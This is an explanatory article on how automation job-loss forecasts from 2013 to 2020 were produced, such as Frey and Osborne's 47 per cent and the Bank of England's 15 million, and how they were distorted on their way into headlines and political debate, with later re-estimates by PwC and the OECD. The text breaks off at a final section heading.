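# How consultancies and sponsored technology events framed automation, 2013 to 2020

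## Who was forecasting automation between 2013 and 2020, and how did a forecast reach the public?

Between 2013 and 2020, automation became a regular subject in newspapers, parliaments and conference programmes. Forecasts usually gave a number, such as the share of jobs that machines might take over or the year by which cars would drive themselves. Some came from university researchers, but many more came from consulting firms, companies that sell market predictions, banks, carmakers and professional speakers. MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) compared estimates of jobs lost worldwide by 2030, which ranged from 400 million to two billion, and concluded that nobody had any idea how many would be lost.

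### Why the subject came back

For decades, most software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Tasks that nobody could spell out step by step, such as steering through traffic, stayed with people, and economists relied on that limit when they judged which jobs were safe from automation. Machine learning loosened the limit by letting programmers supply examples, from which the system works out a statistical rule that connects inputs with correct answers.

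Self-driving vehicles were an early public sign of progress in automation. *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, by Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, recounts that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three competitions for them between 2004 and 2007, and that Google disclosed in 2010 that it had been testing self-driving cars on Californian roads with a safety driver on board. By 2015 image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation had improved sharply, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics later found that the pace had often surprised even specialists. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) describes the match as a watershed but notes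 that AlphaGo could only play Go.

As technology advanced, commentators began to count driving, writing news stories, searching legal documents and reading X-rays among the jobs at risk, though all had seemed to need a person. *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took that argument to general readers.

Americans had also worried about automation two generations earlier. In February 1961 *TIME* ran a story, "The Automation Jobless", which warned that new industries might hire too few people to make up for the jobs that machines removed. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes it at length. The economist Robert Heilbroner expected machines to take over the office worker's sorting, filing and checking as well, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). In August 1964 President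 Lyndon Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It concluded that the general level of demand affected unemployment far more than machinery did, but still recommended an income floor for families and public jobs for the hard-core unemployed. One member, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company made and sold them. Unemployment had meanwhile fallen from 5.4 per cent to about 4, and by the end of the decade the subject had faded from politics.

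In his speech *Labour's Share*, Haldane (2015), the Bank of England's chief economist, observed that the debates about automation in the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s each followed a rise in unemployment and subsided when it fell. This time the machines themselves prompted the debate, when British unemployment stood at 5.3 per cent and had been falling for two years. The contrast is less clear for the United States, where the rate was still above 7 per cent for most of 2013.

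### The producers

The best-known estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. Their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation, and other forecasters copied its method for years afterwards.

Management consultancies, which advise companies and governments for a fee, also issued reports; the most prominent were McKinsey, PwC and Deloitte. Industry analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell research and predictions about technology markets, and their job forecasts tended to look a few years ahead and to give jobs created as well as jobs lost. The bank Citi published with Oxford researchers, and Barclays modelled what investment in automation might add to British manufacturing. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation behind the annual Davos meeting, published a jobs forecast in 2016, as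 did the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The British think tank IPPR also published forecasts.

Carmakers and technology companies made forecasts by announcing products. Agrawal and colleagues' catalogue includes Google, Ford, BMW, Volvo and Tesla, and by 2020 the driverless-taxi developer Motional. Most of these companies named a year between 2017 and 2025. Professional speakers also made forecasts. The largest numbers in the magazine's 2018 list, a billion jobs gone by 2022 and two billion by 2030, came from the futurist Thomas Frey, who is not related to the Frey of the Oxford study.

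These groups overlapped a good deal. Deloitte and the Bank of England had separately extended the Oxford method to Britain, so their figures and Oxford's all came from the same method. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that a senior Deloitte partner and Osborne appeared as witnesses in the same session in June 2016.

### From an estimate to a headline

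A forecaster usually wrote up an estimate in a report, a press office condensed the report, a speaker presented the number on stage, newspapers put it in headlines, and politicians or officials copied it into their own documents. The order varied, and few figures can be traced through every step. One that can is the claim that automation threatened 15 million British jobs, although it came from a central bank, which did not sell consulting services.

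The estimate rested on Frey and Osborne's probabilities for American occupations. The Bank's staff gave each British occupation a probability of automation, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results. An occupation of 100,000 people with a probability of 15 per cent contributes 15,000 jobs to the total. The total was 15 million, nearly half of everyone in work. Only about a third of employment fell into the Bank's high-risk class, which began at 66 per cent; much of the rest of the total came from occupations that the Bank rated as medium or low risk. Frey and Osborne's Oxford study contains no such sum. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact pointed out in *Robots and the future of your job* (2016) that Frey and Osborne did not try to work out how many jobs machines would actually take, and that they set their probabilities over "some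 unspecified number of years".

On 12 November 2015, Haldane told the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, that "up to 15 million jobs could be at risk of automation". He called the estimate "broad brush", and a little later said that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic". The printed text carried a notice that the views were not necessarily the Bank's.

The Bank of England's press release from the same day, *Labour's Share* (2015), is vaguer and also more alarming. It describes "many millions" of jobs as at risk over several decades and omits both the 15 million figure and the remark about pessimism. Journalists took the number from the speech. That evening the *Independent* published Chu (2015) under the headline *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*. The headline omits "up to" and "could", and it attributes to the Bank what its chief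 economist had said under a disclaimer. Both of Haldane's hedges appear in the article's fourth paragraph. The article was therefore more careful than the Bank's release, although its headline was less careful.

Politicians were citing the figure within a week. Parallel Parliament's *Automation* (2015) reproduces a written question of 18 November to ministers about the Bank's claim that up to 15 million jobs "are at risk"; the government replied that technological change could create jobs as well. The following April the House of Lords debated a Deloitte report on technology as a job-creating machine. Parallel Parliament's *Technology and People* (2016) shows that Lord Haskel still cited the Bank in that debate, telling the chamber that 15 million British jobs "are at risk" without mentioning any conditions or time period.

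By October 2016 the Commons committee had finished its inquiry, and ITPro's *Government 'must reskill UK workers to survive AI automation'* gave the Bank of England's figure of 15 million jobs the same period as an Oxford estimate, "the next two decades". Frey and Osborne had written that high-risk occupations might be automated within "perhaps" a decade or two, but the Bank's total covered occupations of every risk level, and Haldane had spoken of the next few decades. The committee was more cautious than the coverage, and wrote in its summary that there was no consensus about what automation would mean for the British workforce.

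Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, revived the figure on 5 December 2016 in a Liverpool lecture, *The Spectre of Monetarism* (Carney, 2016). He said that up to 15 million current jobs "could be automated over time", as quoted in HuffPost UK's *Mark Carney Speech Sees Bank Of England Governor Warn Over Robot Job*. The *Daily Mail* headline the next morning was "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs". Just over a year later, the list in MIT Technology Review put 15 million British jobs under the year 2035, in a table of jobs that automation would create and destroy. Nobody at the Bank had named that year, which is two decades after 2015.

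Similar slips turn up elsewhere. Business Insider's *Every technological revolution mercilessly destroys jobs well before the new ones emerge* reported a World Economic Forum estimate that 5 million jobs would disappear by 2020. The 2018 list gives the Forum's forecast as 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million created in a sample of 15 countries, so the article presented the net loss as the gross loss. Agrawal and colleagues read 633 academic articles in full and found 100 that gave a date or market share for automated cars. Most of those had taken the prediction from someone else.

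### Three kinds of statement

Much of the confusion came from mistaking one kind of claim for another. Technical potential is the share of work that existing or expected technology could do, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone adopts it. For example, the OECD found that 9 per cent of jobs in 21 member countries are automatable. An adoption forecast is an estimate of how much of the technology will be in use by a given date, such as the forecast that automated cars will make up 10 to 25 per cent of all cars by 2030. A product promise is a company's statement about what it intends to sell or operate, such as Ford's stated plan to put a driverless vehicle into a ride service in 2021.

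Estimates of technical potential and forecasts of job losses need different evidence. A laboratory demonstration can support a claim about technical potential, but it does not show how many employers will buy the machine, what regulators will allow or whether customers will accept it. Frey and Osborne listed such barriers themselves. The 2018 list nevertheless put estimates of potential in the same column as dated forecasts of job losses, and the magazine calculated some of the job counts itself from percentages in the reports. It later removed the Oxford study at Frey and Osborne's request, because the study gives neither a number of lost jobs nor a timescale.

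Cars posed a further difficulty, since "self-driving" could mean several things. The engineering body SAE International issued a scale of driving automation in January 2014 and has revised it several times since. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, still has six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency. A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A level 2 car handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but the person must take over when alerted, perhaps with only a few seconds' notice. A level 4 car needs no one to take over as long as it stays within a defined area or set of conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which descend from Google's test cars, are level 4. A level 5 car could drive anywhere,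 in any conditions, that a human driver could manage.

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for the forecasts because many of the predicted benefits depend on level 5, as *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) argues. The distinction was also easy to lose. On 16 August 2016 Ford (2016) announced its "intent" to have a "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021, although on the SAE scale level 4 is "high" automation and only level 5 is "full". Ford's Danish office published the release under a headline promising that Ford would launch cars with no steering wheel or pedals within five years. The Associated Press story, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016), explained in its opening lines that the vehicle would serve ride companies first and private buyers later, but its headline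 mentioned neither the level nor this limit. Even specialists such as Agrawal and colleagues had to guess the level from context when a source did not state it.

### The main reports and announcements, 2013 to 2020

| Date | Who | Report or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne, Oxford | *The Future of Employment* |
| January 2014 | SAE International | Levels of driving automation |
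| 2014 | Brynjolfsson and McAfee | *The Second Machine Age* |
| 2015 | Deloitte | *Technology and People* |
| 12 November 2015 | Haldane | *Labour's Share* |
| 2016 | World Economic Forum | *The Future of Jobs* |
| 2016 | Citi and Oxford | *Technology at Work v2.0* |
| 2016 | OECD | *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* |
| 16 August 2016 | Ford | Driverless vehicle for ride services |
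| 12 October 2016 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | *Robotics and artificial intelligence* |
| 5 December 2016 | Carney | *The Spectre of Monetarism* |
| 2017 | McKinsey | *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* |
| 25 January 2018 | MIT Technology Review | List of job forecasts |
| 2019 | Tesla | Driverless taxi service using owners' cars |
| 2020 | Motional | Driverless taxi service with Lyft |

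## Where did the figure of 47 per cent come from, and what did it measure?

The figure of 47 per cent comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). It is the share of American workers in occupations that scored above 0.7 on a scale of automatability from 0 to 1. The scores came from a statistical model trained on 70 occupations that a group of researchers in Oxford had sorted by hand. The paper describes the method and lists every occupation's score in an appendix.

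Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, thought that automation was no longer confined to rule-based work. They argued that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task unless it involved one of three "engineering bottlenecks". These were perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They estimated technical potential, leaving aside wages, the price of machines and the new jobs that technology might create.

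### Seventy occupations sorted by hand

The data came from O*NET, a database of occupations developed for the US Department of Labor. It lists tasks specific to each occupation and rates all occupations on the same measures, such as how much manual dexterity the work needs. After matching O*NET to the official employment statistics, Frey and Osborne had 702 occupations, covering 97 per cent of American jobs.

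Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations for a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, which a university programme on future technology helped to host. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks of each job, assuming the necessary data existed. They gave an occupation a 1 if they considered every one of its tasks automatable, after allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and described the procedure as "eyeballing" the task lists and job descriptions.

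In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, go through the method stage by stage. They count 37 occupations labelled 1, meaning they were judged fully automatable, and 33 labelled 0, meaning they were not. Cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and accountants were labelled 1, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers, hairdressers, waiters and economists were labelled 0.

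### From 70 occupations to 702

To score the remaining 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to represent the three bottlenecks. They used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often a job requires working in cramped spaces for perception and manipulation; originality and knowledge of the fine arts for creative intelligence; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others for social intelligence. Most of the ratings measure the level of ability a job demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is in the middle and open-heart surgery is high.

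One can picture each occupation as a point whose position depends on its nine ratings. Seventy of the points carry a label. The classifier, a type of program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, fits a smooth surface over the points, high where the 1s gather and low where the 0s gather. The height of the surface at any other point, call it *f*, then gives a probability for that occupation:

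P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A surface height of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a height of about 0.85 gives 0.7, and a height of 3 gives 0.95. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, the height returns to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The score therefore measures how closely an occupation resembles, on nine ratings, the ones that the workshop considered automatable.

Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as fallible and let the program score the 70 labelled occupations as well. Surveyors, labelled 1, scored only 0.38, and judicial law clerks scored 0.41. Waiters, labelled 0, received a high score. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that events had proved the program right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. The chain shows that a restaurant can run without waiters, which is the sort of claim the study makes, but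 it provides very little evidence about how many waiters will lose their jobs.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This means that, given one automatable and one non-automatable occupation chosen at random, it would rank them in the right order about 89 times in 100. A simpler model scored 0.827. The test measured agreement with the labels assigned at the workshop, so it would not detect a mistake that ran through all of them. In its later account of the research, the university claimed only that the results were "at least self-consistent".

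### The cut-off

In the last step, Frey and Osborne sorted the 702 occupations by probability, calling those above 0.7 high risk and those below 0.3 low risk. They then added up the people who worked in each group in 2010. The result was 47 per cent of workers at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. The 47 per cent therefore includes every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.71 and none in an occupation with a probability of 0.69.

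Any such threshold is arbitrary, and Coelli and Borland calculated how much the figure depended on it. Their count excludes the self-employed, so a threshold of 0.7 gives 48 per cent rather than 47. They also fitted two models of their own to the same 70 labels and nine ratings.

| Cut-off for high risk | Frey and Osborne's scores | Coelli and Borland's simple model | Coelli and Borland's more flexible model |
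|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises the figure to 64 per cent of all jobs, because it adds occupations such as customer service representatives (0.55), teacher assistants (0.56) and car mechanics (0.59). Raising it to 0.9 reduces the figure to 31 per cent. Both cut-offs are as defensible as the one Frey and Osborne used, but a reader who sees only "47 per cent" cannot tell how much the result depends on that choice. The choice of model also matters. At Frey and Osborne's cut-off, both alternative models give a higher figure than theirs, so not all of their choices raised the estimate.

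### Objections to the method

The labels matter most, since everything else depends on them. Coelli and Borland take accountants and auditors as their example. O*NET lists seventeen tasks for the occupation, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about regulation and designing new accounting systems. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how a group that had read the list could have agreed that equipment could do all of it. The workshop's question concerned the state of the art in 2013, so what later software can do with a set of accounts does not settle the point. Frey and Osborne also did not explain how they combined the participants' views.

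The wording of the question adds to the difficulty, because the group had to assume that the data were available, and collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Coelli and Borland find that twelve of the thirteen professional and technical occupations they examine with a label of 1 rate average or above for "getting information", so the workshop had in effect assumed away part of the work. They also suggest that technologists tend to overrate technology, but this is weaker, because it rests on research into other groups, such as surgeons judging their own treatments, and they offer no evidence about the people at the workshop.

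Osborne and Frey later described a more thorough procedure than "eyeballing" suggests, in which the experts assessed each task of the 70 occupations from detailed descriptions. The 2013 paper contains no task-by-task record, so outsiders cannot check which account is more accurate.

Another objection is that if dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, jobs that demand more of it should have lower scores. In Frey and Osborne's own results, the average rating for manual dexterity is 22 in low-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk ones and 36 in high-risk ones. Coelli and Borland confirm that all three perception and manipulation ratings rise with the final scores, and find that none is clearly related to the workshop's labels. The six creative and social ratings do fit the theory.

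This is probably partly because jobs that need skilled hands tend to rate low on originality and persuasion, so a comparison on dexterity alone also picks up the lack of those skills. When Coelli and Borland put all nine ratings into one simple model, manual dexterity and cramped work made a label of 1 less likely, as expected, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely. With only 70 cases and nine overlapping ratings, each of these results is weak evidence on its own. In a footnote, they raise a more basic doubt about whether the classifier can represent a bottleneck at all. One task that a machine cannot do should be enough to keep a job from full automation, however easy the rest of the work is, and it is unclear whether a smooth function of nine ratings can capture that.

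The third objection concerns the shape of the results. Most of the 702 probabilities lie near 0 or 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne suggested treating the scale as "a rough timeline", with a wave of automation among high-scoring jobs, then a "technological plateau", then a slower second wave once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland reply that the gap in the middle is most likely a product of the method, because the workshop had sorted jobs into two piles of nearly equal size, leaving out the doubtful cases, and the formula that turns heights into probabilities pushes clear cases towards the ends.

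Osborne and Frey think the bunching shows that the model is confident, and that its success on the hidden labels justifies this confidence. But the measure they cite depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could do just as well with every probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Even if the confidence is justified, it is confidence that a job belongs in one group or the other. The calculation does not include time, so it does not support the idea of two waves.

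### What the paper claimed

The abstract of the 2013 paper states, without a date or qualification, that about 47 per cent of total US employment is at risk. In a section on limitations near the end, Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating what computers could replace "over some unspecified number of years", and added: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They explained that cheap labour, regulation and public resistance might slow automation, and that a machine that takes over some tasks may free the worker for others. They also noted that in 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

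Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne made stronger claims. In the introduction they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". In the results they wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". In the conclusion they repeated that they had made no attempt to count actual job losses, but two sentences later they described the jobs at risk as ones that "could be automated relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two". One sentence gives the period first as an unspecified number of years and then as "perhaps a decade or two".

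Coelli and Borland criticise *The Future of Employment* severely in other respects, but they accept that its purpose was to estimate potential and judge its method on that basis, which seems fair. But a journalist who wrote that half of American jobs might go within twenty years was using a period given in the paper, which qualified it with "perhaps".

### Why the figure travelled

Nobody seems to have tested why this estimate spread when so many others did not. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects of automation*, a case study written for the national assessment of British research, credits the paper with giving policymakers "quantitative, actionable information" that earlier work had lacked. The university had good reason to present the paper as influential, but this is a plausible explanation for the estimate's spread, since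 earlier economists had mostly offered categories of work, and "nearly half" is much easier to repeat than a category.

The appendix ranked the 702 occupations from lowest score to highest, starting with recreational therapists at 0.0028, so readers could look up their own jobs. In 2015 the BBC turned the scores into an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", adding British job numbers and wages from Deloitte and the national statistics office. According to the case study, the tool had 1.3 million views on its first day and two million within a week. Rankings were also easy to turn into articles. Business Insider's *These are the 13 jobs in London* took its list of endangered jobs from a Deloitte ranking based on the Oxford scores.

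The university's name stayed attached to the figure, even when a company had produced the new version. The scores were also public and tied to standard occupation codes, which helped the figure spread. Anyone with a national table of employment by occupation, and a way of matching the American codes to it, could produce a percentage for another country without holding a workshop or training a classifier. Osborne and Frey say they released the data so others could build on it. By August 2020 the 2017 journal version had 7,625 citations.

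### Deloitte, Citi and the other versions

Frey and Osborne worked on several of the new versions themselves. For Deloitte's *Agiletown* (2014), they applied the scores to 369 British occupations and estimated that 35 per cent of jobs in the UK, and 30 per cent in London, were at high risk "over the next two decades". They no longer qualified the forecast with "perhaps". Deloitte combined the estimate with a survey of 100 London organisations, 73 per cent of which planned to increase their staff within five years, and concluded that new jobs would outweigh the losses. One of the project's collaborators called the findings "dramatic" in an essay published by the Centre for London, a think tank.

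Reporters made Deloitte's figures sound more like forecasts. The trade site Consultancy.uk, in *Deloitte: Robots threatening a third of UK workforce* (2014), wrote that the "robot revolution" would displace almost 35 per cent of British jobs within twenty years. City A.M. gave the figure as a number of jobs in *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots*. The Bank of England's larger figure of 15 million, a year later, came from the same probabilities but was not limited to high-risk occupations. Deloitte was not always careful with its wording either, and wrote in the notes to a later press release that its 2014 report had "forecasted" the 35 per cent.

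Deloitte's *From Brawn to Brains* next compared the scores with past changes in British employment, between 2001 and 2015, using cut-offs of 33 and 66 per cent rather than 30 and 70. Low-scoring occupations had gained nearly 3.5 million jobs and high-scoring ones had lost more than 800,000, from which Deloitte concluded that automation had created about four times as many jobs as it had destroyed. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because it shows which occupations grew but cannot separate the effect of technology from those of an ageing population, public spending or trade. Care workers, teaching assistants and nurses were among the fastest-growing jobs. In the foreword, Deloitte said more cautiously that technology had "potentially contributed" to the losses. Within a year, the same scores had been used to warn about the next two decades and to reassure people about the previous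 14 years.

Citi, the American bank, had a closer connection. It supported a new Oxford research programme on technology and employment, which Frey and Osborne directed together, and published reports with them for its clients. The first, *Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, 2015), broke the 47 per cent down by industry, from 87 per cent of jobs at high risk in accommodation and food services to 10 per cent in the information industry. It also collected estimates for European countries that other groups had derived from the scores. For Sweden, a study that used 22 broad occupational groups put the share at 47 per cent, another with 109 occupations at 53 per cent, and a third with 353 occupations at 37 per cent. For Britain, the estimate was 47 per cent with the broad groups and 35 per cent with 369 occupations. Frey and Osborne warned that the version with 22 groups probably overstated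 the risk, because it combined occupations with very different probabilities of automation.

The second report, *Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, 2016), used World Bank data to extend the estimates worldwide. The average share of jobs that could be automated was 57 per cent in OECD countries, compared with 69 per cent in India, 77 per cent in China and 85 per cent in Ethiopia. The 2015 report had already explained that poorer countries tend to have a larger share of automatable jobs because low wages have discouraged automation. Ethiopia's figure partly reflects this, and is hardly a forecast that employers there were about to automate.

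The wording in these publications also became less accurate. The foreword to the 2016 report, signed by Citi's head of research and the director of the Oxford Martin School, describes a methodology that "predicted" that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk. The Oxford Martin School's web page announcing the report, *Technology at Work v2.0* (2016), gives the period as "over the next two decades". By June 2019, a page on the series (Frey 2019, in *Technology at Work v4.0*) wrongly listed India and China as members of the OECD. Coelli and Borland list further applications of the scores to Australia, Finland, Norway, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. Governments also cited the original figure.

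### Frey and Osborne's later explanations

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey objected to how people had read their work. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. It had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to recent technology, and it "said nothing about the pace". They said others had wrongly taken it to imply an employment apocalypse. They compared the situation with 1900, when agriculture employed over 40 per cent of the American workforce. The share is now below 2 per cent, so a large potential for automation need not mean mass unemployment.

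The comparison with farm work helps put the size of the number in perspective, but the decline of farm work took most of a century, and the paper had suggested a decade or two. The claim that the study did not address pace is hard to reconcile with its phrase "relatively soon" and its rough timeline. The Oxford Martin School did not keep to that claim consistently. Fourteen months later, its *Robot-proof* (2019) again described the paper as a "startling prediction".

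Frey himself called the study a prediction, "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", in an interview with the New Statesman seven years after publication. He also worried that people had misunderstood it. A job at higher risk of automation will not necessarily be automated, he said, because that also depends on employers' willingness to use machines and on social, political and economic conditions that are hard to predict. When the magazine spoke to him again, ten years after publication, the paper had almost 12,000 citations. It had been his first published work as a postdoctoral researcher, and he said he had not expected the attention.

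## Why did later reports give such different figures?

Most of the economists and consultants who revised the 47 per cent figure kept the judgements that Frey and Osborne had collected about which occupations machines could take over, but changed the way of counting. Different teams combined those judgements with the same survey of workers and estimated that 9, 10 and 38 per cent of American jobs were at high risk. Others, such as the McKinsey Global Institute and the World Economic Forum, counted hours of work or asked employers what they expected, and published totals in millions of jobs.

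### One office, counted several ways

In a hypothetical office of ten people, each person has ten tasks that take equal time. Six are invoice clerks and four are client advisers. A machine can do everything in the standard job description of an invoice clerk, but the clerks also do things the description leaves out, such as calming angry suppliers. The machine can do eight of one clerk's tasks and six of each of the other five clerks' tasks. It can do one task for each of two advisers and none for the other two. In total, it can do 40 of the office's 100 tasks.

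Different methods can give different figures for the same workplace. Suppose it has ten employees, six of them clerks. An analyst who classifies whole occupations by their job descriptions will call the clerks automatable and put 60 per cent of the jobs at risk. Another analyst interviews all ten people, counts a job as high risk only if the machine can do at least seven of its tasks, and finds one such job, or 10 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to six tasks raises the figure to 60 per cent, because the machine can do exactly six of the tasks in each of the other five clerks' jobs. Measuring the share of working time the machine could save gives 40 per cent, and an analyst who assumes that employers cut staff in proportion to the hours saved will report four jobs lost. An analyst who counts only the jobs the machine could do from beginning to end will find none.

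These analysts are all correct and agree about the machine, but they have described only its technical potential. Suppose the firm uses the machine for 20 tasks, because automating the rest would cost more than it saved, and cuts two jobs. Cheaper invoicing then attracts customers, and the firm hires two more advisers. The gross loss is 20 per cent of the jobs, and the net loss is zero.

### The OECD's 9 per cent

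In 2016 the OECD published *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper it had commissioned from three economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks workers what they do in their jobs and records their education, pay and abilities. From the American answers, they estimated how the score Frey and Osborne had given a person's occupation varied with that person's tasks and other characteristics. They then used this relationship to give each worker in 21 countries a separate score.

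The survey data sorted occupations only into broad groups, and a group could contain many Oxford occupations with very different scores. Arntz and colleagues therefore assigned each American worker every score found in the worker's group. They then used a model to predict a score from the worker's tasks, gave more weight to the candidate scores closest to the prediction, and refitted the model with the new weights. They repeated these steps until the weights stopped changing.

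Only 9 per cent of American workers scored 70 per cent or more. The average for the 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Most workers whom the Oxford study had scored near 0 or 100 now had scores closer to the middle.

Arntz and colleagues explained the fall by pointing out that many supposedly automatable jobs involve contact with other people. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but in another American survey, with finer occupation codes, only 24 per cent of these clerks had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the figures were 92 per cent and 4 per cent. The examples show that Frey and Osborne's scores overlooked a good deal of ordinary work, but not that contact protects a job, since an online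 shop sells goods without a conversation.

Some German evidence supported a low figure. Arntz and colleagues estimated 12 per cent for Germany, and another study using a different method had found 15 per cent, whereas one that simply applied the Oxford scores to German occupations had found 59. In a representative survey, 13 per cent of German employees thought machines were likely to replace them, though workers' opinions are weak evidence about what machines can do.

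The 9 per cent figure is an estimate of potential automation, with no date attached. Arntz and colleagues warned that it "must not be equated with actual or expected employment losses". They expected adoption to be slow, workers to move to other tasks and new technology to create jobs. Their estimate also relied on Frey and Osborne's assessment of the technology, which Arntz and colleagues thought probably overstated what machines could do.

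### How PwC got 38 per cent from the same survey

The consultancy PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (March 2017), by Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth, used PIAAC and the Oxford scores to estimate the share of jobs at potential high risk by the early 2030s. The estimates were 38 per cent in the United States, 35 in Germany, 30 in Britain and 21 in Japan. The comparable figures from Arntz and colleagues were about 9 per cent for the United States and 10 for Britain.

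Berriman and Hawksworth first reproduced the low American estimate, then argued that it came from a weak model. They reran the calculation with larger sets of information about the workers. As the model's predictions improved, the scores spread towards the two ends, and more of them passed 70 per cent, the threshold for high risk. A model with no predictive power would give every worker the average score, which is below 70 per cent, and so would find nobody at high risk. PwC kept the repeated calculation only to choose among the candidate scores, and built a stronger model for the rest.

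But both teams trained their models to predict the Oxford scores. A perfect model would reproduce those scores, including the assumption that everyone in an occupation faces the same risk, so better predictions were bound to bring the figure closer to 47 per cent. PwC had a good argument that 9 per cent was too low if Frey and Osborne's judgements were applied to individual jobs, but the test could not show that 38 per cent was closer to the true share of jobs at risk.

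Coelli and Borland, who also criticised the 47 per cent estimate, made a related criticism in 2019. The PIAAC data divide occupations into only 39 groups and cover a fixed list of tasks. Coelli and Borland argued that the gap between 47 and 9 per cent arises mainly because such data miss differences between the occupations within each group, not because of differences between workers in the same occupation. If a group contains one occupation with a score of 95 per cent and another with 20, and the survey questions cannot tell them apart, the model will give workers in both an intermediate score, and those in the first will fall below the cut-off. Coarse groups do not always lower an estimate, however. They raised it in the Swedish studies that applied the Oxford scores directly.

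### The OECD's 14 per cent

The OECD's next estimate dealt with part of this problem. In *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) used the original Oxford expert assessment with a finer classification of occupations, and checked the method on national data from Germany and Britain. They used the Canadian part of PIAAC because it had detailed occupation codes, according to Quintini's 2019 conference presentation of the same title. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the model drew on 4,656 individual observations, compared with Frey and Osborne's 70 occupations.

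Nedelkoska and Quintini found that 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent of jobs in Norway to 33 per cent in Slovakia. Another 32 per cent had a probability between 50 and 70 per cent, and they described these jobs as facing significant change. Like the 9 per cent figure, these are estimates of potential automation, and the OECD cautioned that it was unclear how much of it would happen.

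The estimate rose from 9 to 14 per cent partly because the two averages cover different countries. For the United States alone, it rose only from 9 to 10 per cent. The finer occupation codes therefore did not produce a figure close to Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, which is evidence that coarse groups do not fully explain the gap. This is not settled, because the 2018 model differed from the earlier one in other ways, and any model that predicts individual scores imperfectly will place too many of them in the middle.

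### From potential to jobs lost and gained

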